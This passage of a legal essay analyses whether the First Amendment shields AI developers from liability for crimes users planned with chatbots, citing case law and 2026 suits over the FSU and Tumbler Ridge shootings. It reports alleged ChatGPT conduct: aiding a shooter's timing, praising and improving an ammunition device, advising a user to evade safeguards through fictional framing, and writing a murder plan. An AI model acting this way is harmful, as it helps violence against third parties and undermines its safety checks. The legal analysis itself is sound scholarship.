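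For false speech, they propose replacing the inquiry into mental states with an objective test. A company would be liable only if it hadn't used standard practices to reduce the risk of falsehoods, and a safe harbour would protect companies that followed agreed best practices from liability. Those practices might include human feedback during training, a procedure for handling reports of persistent errors, and limits on what a model says about sensitive subjects. They reject strict liability, which would apply however careful the company had been, because it could shut down the industry.

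The proposal was written for defamation and is harder to defend for accurate information. Nobody loses much if a developer suppresses an invented criminal record. But a developer that had to take reasonable care against the misuse of true information would have a reason to refuse legitimate users, such as nurses and novelists, as well as poisoners. Even for defamation, the proposal faces a constitutional difficulty, because the Supreme Court based the mental-state rule for public officials on the First Amendment, and a legislature can't repeal that rule. The three writers answer that the rule seems less applicable to a system that has no state of mind, but courts would have to agree.

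### What a warning proves

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) suggests that a person defamed by a chatbot can sometimes create the knowledge the law requires by telling the company about the error. Suppose a chatbot keeps telling users, falsely, that a certain senator was convicted of fraud. If nobody at the company knows, the senator can't meet the *Sullivan* standard. But if the senator writes to explain the error, the company takes no reasonable steps to fix it, and the chatbot repeats the story, then the company knows that its software is spreading a particular falsehood.

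Reasonable steps don't have to work perfectly. In an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh sketches a filter for false claims about a person. He concedes that it would block some innocent mentions of that person and miss some false claims, since models word their answers differently each time.

A warning about accurate information proves less than a warning about the senator story, which is false whoever reads it. Suppose the police tell a developer that a murderer used its chatbot to find out which poisons a routine autopsy would miss. The developer then knows that the answer can help a killer, but the next person to ask may well be a toxicology student or a crime writer. Volokh raised this problem in 2005 about chemistry textbooks that bomb-makers also use. A warning that a particular customer is planning a murder is much more useful to a plaintiff, because it concerns the person who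 will receive the answer.

In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) extends the notice argument to false information that causes physical harm, such as bad medical advice. He doesn't extend it to accurate information that criminals misuse, and calls the constitutional status of that speech "difficult and unresolved". If the law reaches only purposeful distribution, he thinks AI companies will be liable only if the employees responsible for the software were deliberately trying to promote crime. He considers liability for knowing distribution possible and liability for negligent distribution unlikely. In each case, he expects AI companies to face much the same rule as ordinary publishers.

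### Why negligence claims usually fail

Negligence would be the easiest mental state for a victim to prove, but courts have been reluctant to let people sue publishers for it. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a deadly species. A federal appeals court rejected their negligence and product-liability claims against the publisher, partly for First Amendment reasons. The court left open liability for intentional or malicious misrepresentation.

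*Herceg v. Hustler* (1987) arose from the death of a 14-year-old boy who had apparently tried a dangerous sexual practice that a magazine article described and warned against. A jury awarded damages for incitement, but an appeals court overturned the award because the article hadn't incited him, and it refused to base liability on negligence instead. Henderson and colleagues list *Herceg* among several cases in which courts denied liability on facts less extreme than those in *Rice*.

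Both decisions reflect the worry that if a jury can decide after each injury that publication was careless, publishers, who can't foresee what every reader will do, will be safest publishing nothing that might hurt anyone. Tort law is a separate obstacle to liability, because publishers generally owe strangers no duty to be accurate. But courts have held the makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for errors, which the judges in *Winter* explained by comparing a chart to a compass. And in a California case, Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997), a student could sue school districts that had written glowing references for an administrator who later assaulted her.

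A plaintiff might describe a chatbot as a defective tool and argue that it should have had better safeguards. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, thinks this label shouldn't matter. If what the chatbot said caused the harm, he argues, a negligence or design claim restricts speech because of its content and should face strict scrutiny, which few such claims would survive.

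This argument is strongest when the developer, like a publisher, can't tell its readers apart. But a book is the same for every reader, while a chatbot can answer someone who says he is writing a novel differently from someone who says he is about to kill his wife. A duty to refuse only the second person would deprive other readers of very little. *Winter* and *Herceg* don't address that possibility, because an encyclopedia or magazine can't respond to what its reader says.

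### A statute that separates purpose from knowledge

Congress drew a similar distinction in 1999, in a criminal statute on explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. One part of 18 U.S.C. section 842(p) forbids teaching people how to make or use them, or distributing that information, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. The speaker needn't know who that person will be. Another part forbids giving such teaching or information to a particular person while "knowing that such person intends" to use it for such a crime, even if the speaker doesn't want the crime to happen.

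In *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh argues that the rule against giving information to someone the speaker knows is planning a crime is constitutional. He thinks the rule against publishing with criminal intent is unconstitutional, though he finds the arguments for it plausible. His conclusion may be surprising because purpose is normally more blameworthy than knowledge. Under the rule he accepts, someone teaching bomb-making who knows what one student is planning can stop teaching that student and carry on with the rest of the class.

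The statute is criminal and covers only certain weapons, so it wouldn't decide most civil suits. But its known-recipient rule fits chatbots better than books, since a chatbot answers one user at a time. The rule also requires the developer to know that user's intention, and knowing that some users will ask about bombs for bad reasons isn't enough.

### One question in four settings

A man asks a chatbot the earlier question about which poisons a routine autopsy would miss, receives an accurate answer and murders his business partner. The partner's widow sues the developer.

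If the man asked anonymously and said nothing else, she would probably lose. The company knew at most that a few of the people who ask such questions are dangerous, and such general knowledge wasn't enough for liability in *Taamneh*. Many people would read the answer for lawful purposes, so Volokh would protect it, and *Winter* and *Herceg* would be obstacles to a negligence claim. Her best constitutional argument would be Salib's, that a chatbot's answers deserve less protection than a book does.

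Suppose the man first typed that he intended to kill his partner, and the chatbot answered anyway. A friend who gave him the same answer after hearing this would lose First Amendment protection under the exception Volokh proposed in 2005 for help to people the speaker knows are likely to commit a crime. It is unclear whether the company knew of the man's intent, because its servers received the sentence and its model used it to produce the reply, but no employee read it.

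The company would say that only people can have knowledge. It can know what its employees learn at work, but a model isn't an employee, and *Taamneh* requires conscious participation. The platforms' algorithms in that case processed ISIS's posts, and the Court didn't treat that as awareness of the attack. If processing counted as awareness, an email provider whose spam filter scans every message would know about every crime its customers discuss by email.

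The widow has a good argument that this software differs from a spam filter, which doesn't answer the email it scans. The company gave the software a job that a human adviser could have done, and the software took the man's words as input before helping him. If that can never count as knowledge, a company can avoid liability by replacing people with programs. Her case would be stronger if a safety filter had labelled the message as a murder threat and managers had arranged for nobody to see such labels. That begins to look like wilful blindness, although she would have to show that the managers believed this man, and not merely some users, was probably planning a crime.

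A court following *Taamneh* closely would probably find that a company doesn't have actual knowledge of a user's message just because its system processed it. But the First Amendment objection to a negligence claim is weakest when a user has revealed in his messages that he is dangerous, because the company doesn't need to guess which of its millions of users is a threat. Refusing to help such users might also block a novelist drafting a killer's confession, but it would restrict far less lawful speech than refusing everyone who asks about poisons.

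Suppose next that employees had read the man's earlier conversations and flagged his account for planning a murder, but left it open. The suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise a version of this problem. Because people at the company had information about a particular customer, the gap in knowledge that protected Cox in Sotomayor's opinion is much smaller here. The company could still cite *Taamneh* to argue that it had no duty to close his account. The widow would answer that she is also complaining about the advice the chatbot went on to give him.

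Much would depend on what the flag meant. If the reviewers concluded that he intended to kill his partner, she could argue that the company knowingly helped him. If they thought he was probably venting, they knew of a risk, which is closer to recklessness. A warning about a threat made a year earlier may also be weak evidence of what he intended when he asked about poisons. Even if the company clearly knew his intent, a court that adopted the majority's rule from *Cox* would rule for the company unless the company had encouraged the crime or tailored its service to it.

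Finally, suppose a seller fine-tunes a model to plan killings and advertises it to people who want someone dead. The widow no longer needs to prove that the seller knew this buyer's plan. The advertising and design are evidence of purpose, as they were in *Rice*, and would satisfy even the *Cox* majority's test. Calling a model "uncensored" wouldn't be enough, since Volokh notes that some developers boast of this and many of their customers have lawful reasons to want it. Kagan made a similar point about guns that appeal to both cartels and ordinary buyers. The company that trained the original model would be much less likely to be liable than the seller, unless it knew what the seller was doing and helped.

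## How are courts treating the free-speech defence in suits over crimes planned with chatbots?

On April 17, 2025, a student named Phoenix Ikner killed two people and seriously wounded five others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was among the dead, sued Ikner and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in the local federal court on May 10, 2026. She and OpenAI are now arguing there over whether the First Amendment protects the company.

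### The Florida State University suits

Citing chat logs that Florida police obtained, Joshi alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about loneliness, suicide, Hitler and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's handgun and shotgun, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. When he asked how many victims it would take for a school shooting to make national news, ChatGPT answered that three or more deaths were usually enough. He also asked when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered that it was between 11:30 and 1:30 on weekdays, and he began shooting at about 11:57.

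Individually, most of these answers are dual-use information. A visitor may want to avoid the lunchtime crowd, a new gun owner needs to know how the safety works, and a journalism student might ask what makes national news. Under Volokh's 2005 argument, the First Amendment would protect each answer if it appeared in a book.

Joshi's case therefore depends on Ikner's conversations taken together, which she argues "would have led any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack. This partly addresses the worry about innocent readers, since very few of them would ask all of Ikner's questions. But it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about him. She alleges "actual or constructive knowledge", and constructive knowledge means only that the company should have known, which is close to negligence.

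OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026. It argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi responded in October that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. Free speech is therefore in dispute, but Law360's summaries don't make clear whether OpenAI relied on its own right to speak or on its users' right to receive information. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

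OpenAI's choice between those rights matters because a company that claims ChatGPT's answers as its own speech will find it harder to argue that it didn't know what they contained. Relying on the listener's right avoids that problem. To get around Section 230, which covers only content supplied by others, Joshi argues that OpenAI is responsible for creating the information behind ChatGPT's responses. This creates a similar difficulty for her, because stressing OpenAI's part in creating the responses makes it easier for OpenAI to call them its own expression.

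Other victims have sued. Reese Gourley, a student Ikner shot, filed a federal suit in August 2026 seeking punitive damages, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over such violence. Its claims include negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability (Rohrer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*). A free-speech defence may be weakest against the trade-practices claim, because that claim can rest on what OpenAI told its customers rather than on what ChatGPT told Ikner, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The first page of the complaint reproduces OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", with a footnote that reads "Not so", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and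 Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

On September 28, Florida also asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). OpenAI would need a different constitutional argument against such an order than against damages for particular answers.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is also conducting a criminal investigation. Joshi quotes him as saying "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". OpenAI would need a free-speech defence to a criminal case only if Uthmeier brought charges, and a prosecutor would then have to prove what people at the company knew or intended.

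### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits have evidence that OpenAI's employees knew something about the attacker before the killings. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in the British Columbia town, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that she had repeatedly described gun violence and that OpenAI's employees debated whether to call the police. The company decided not to, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" about that.

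In suits filed on September 2, plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

Sharma (2026) counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases in the federal court for Northern California in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Families filed seven in April and thirty on September 2. The province and the local school board sued together on September 21 to recover public money, including the cost of a new school. The province's eight claims have the same headings as the first eight in one of the April suits. Its main negligence claim relies on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have a duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens. No court has yet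 extended that duty to an AI company.

The province also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting a mass shooting by continuing to supply ChatGPT to someone it knew was dangerous. It alleges actual knowledge and intent "on information and belief", meaning it believes this but doesn't yet claim direct evidence. The flagged account is much better evidence than the general awareness that was not enough in *Taamneh*. But OpenAI closed that account about eight months before the shooting, and it is hard to argue that banning a customer helped her. The province would probably have to show that OpenAI knew who was using the second account, or deliberately avoided finding out.

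In mid-September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its first argument was that any legal action should take place in British Columbia, not the United States (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

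OpenAI also argues that no law required it to report Van Rootselaar's conversations to the police, in a motion the court released in less redacted form on December 7. The company denies that a chatbot developer has a therapist's special duty to warn. IT之家 describes the motion as resting on the absence of a duty and does not mention the First Amendment.

OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. The plaintiffs had alleged that an update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version, said she would switch to another company's AI, and used ChatGPT over 90% less from then on.

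These numbers help OpenAI against a claim that it built a chatbot without reliable safeguards, but they don't measure how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT called a 3D-printed ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute" and advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional. If that is right, it weakens OpenAI's best excuse for answering her, that a chatbot can't distinguish someone planning a killing from someone writing fiction.

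The refusals may even weaken OpenAI's defence against the claim that it should have called the police. A customer with 1,800 refused requests looks more alarming than one with none, although the plaintiffs would still have to show that a person at the company noticed.

### The North Carolina suit

A suit filed in November 2026 concerns advice that is much harder to describe as meant for a wider audience. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. The suit accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety.

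If the allegation is accurate, this is the hardest of the three sets of facts for a developer to defend as speech. A plan to kill a particular man has almost no innocent use, unlike Ikner's question about lunchtime crowds, and ChatGPT gave the plan to one person rather than publishing it. Volokh's exception for help to a known criminal would cover a human friend who wrote the same plan. OpenAI would presumably answer that nobody at the company knew the plan existed, a defence that doesn't depend on whether the plan was protected speech.

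### Pleading design instead of content

Plaintiffs try to avoid the free-speech defence by blaming OpenAI for how it built and ran ChatGPT rather than for ChatGPT's outputs. Joshi argues that ChatGPT is "akin to a tangible product", noting that it has an icon and that people operate it by swiping.

Tyler Tone of FIRE thinks that such claims still punish content. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes a suit against Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a series that depicts a teenager's suicide. The family of a girl who killed herself blamed Netflix for giving no warning and for using an algorithm that steered vulnerable children towards the series, and argued that their complaint wasn't about the series itself. The court rejected that argument because "Without the content, there would be no claim." Another federal court dismissed claims that blamed video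 games for the Columbine school shooting because it found that any defect lay in the games' ideas and messages.

The Netflix court's reasoning suggests testing the claims against OpenAI by asking whether the plaintiff would still have a complaint if ChatGPT had refused every dangerous request.

Joshi would lose most of her design-defect claim. Her list of defects includes "the ability to generate hazardous guidance and instructions", which describes output. One safeguard she proposes is a standing instruction to the model: "Do not provide instructions on how to shoot someone in the head." That rule may be sensible, but it governs content, so a court that awarded damages for its absence would be penalising OpenAI for what ChatGPT said. She also objects to ChatGPT's flattery of Ikner and the follow-up questions it asked to keep him talking, which are closer to product features but also consist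 of words.

Part of the design claim survives the free-speech defence. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built a system that recognised dangerous intent and sent Ikner's conversations to a human reviewer. A court could judge OpenAI's failure to do so from what Ikner typed, without deciding whether the First Amendment protected ChatGPT's answers.

Failure-to-warn claims do less well. Joshi faults OpenAI for not telling the public that ChatGPT could validate delusions or help someone plan an attack, so the alleged wrong is OpenAI's silence. But the danger she wanted OpenAI to disclose was what ChatGPT might say, and the family that sued Netflix lost on a similar claim. A warning also seems unlikely to have stopped Ikner, who wanted to kill people. Joshi answers that it might have helped others notice and intervene.

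Joshi and the province also plead negligent entrustment, the theory that lets a victim sue someone who lends a car to a known drunk. They can then describe the wrong as giving a dangerous person access to ChatGPT, rather than as what ChatGPT said. But access to a chatbot that refused every request would have harmed nobody, so the plaintiffs still have to rely on ChatGPT's answers to explain how access caused the shooting. The province has the stronger claim because OpenAI had already banned Van Rootselaar once.

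The failure-to-report claim passes the test easily. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could bring it even if ChatGPT had refused every request, because it concerns what Van Rootselaar typed, what OpenAI's reviewers concluded and what its managers decided. The same is true of the province's claim that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. An objection by OpenAI that a duty to report would force it to speak to the police looks weak, because therapists already have a duty that can require a warning.

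Plaintiffs who gain that advantage have a harder time establishing a duty, because tort law generally doesn't require people to report a dangerous stranger. This is why the province needs *Tarasoff*. OpenAI has good reason to dispute that it had a duty in the California litigation, where the strongest claim against it barely involves ChatGPT's speech.

Tone accepts that his argument has limits, because the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to criminal conduct. He contrasts a stranger who explains in general terms how people commit a crime with one who learns that you plan to rob a particular bank and coaches you through it, and he calls the second "informed collaboration". He doubts that developers will often collaborate in this way, because they can't follow every user's conversation and because failing to prevent harm isn't the same as helping. These reasons are weaker where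 employees reviewed the account, as they did in Van Rootselaar's case.

### What judges have decided

The rulings so far have been about procedure. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself continue its suit against OpenAI. Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that a separate state case by the mother's estate would resolve the federal claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. He did not rule on whether the First Amendment protected anything ChatGPT had told the man.

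On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, refused OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret. At the plaintiffs' request, she held back conversations that gave "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons. She also called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a troubled minor "a central issue in these cases", The Canadian Press reports. OpenAI could quote that as evidence that the suits are about content. But Corley made the remark while explaining what the public should be able to read, and she didn't rule on whether the responses were protected speech or whether OpenAI was liable for them.

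When the first families sued in April, Miller (2026) wrote in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that their cases might let American courts settle whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. That now looks less likely. If Corley finds that OpenAI had no duty to the victims, she can dismiss the negligence claims without addressing the First Amendment. If she sends the cases to British Columbia, as OpenAI argues she should, the company would probably lose its free-speech defence, because a Canadian court won't be bound by the First Amendment. Joshi's suit is more likely to produce a ruling on speech, though her judge could also decide it on duty or knowledge alone.
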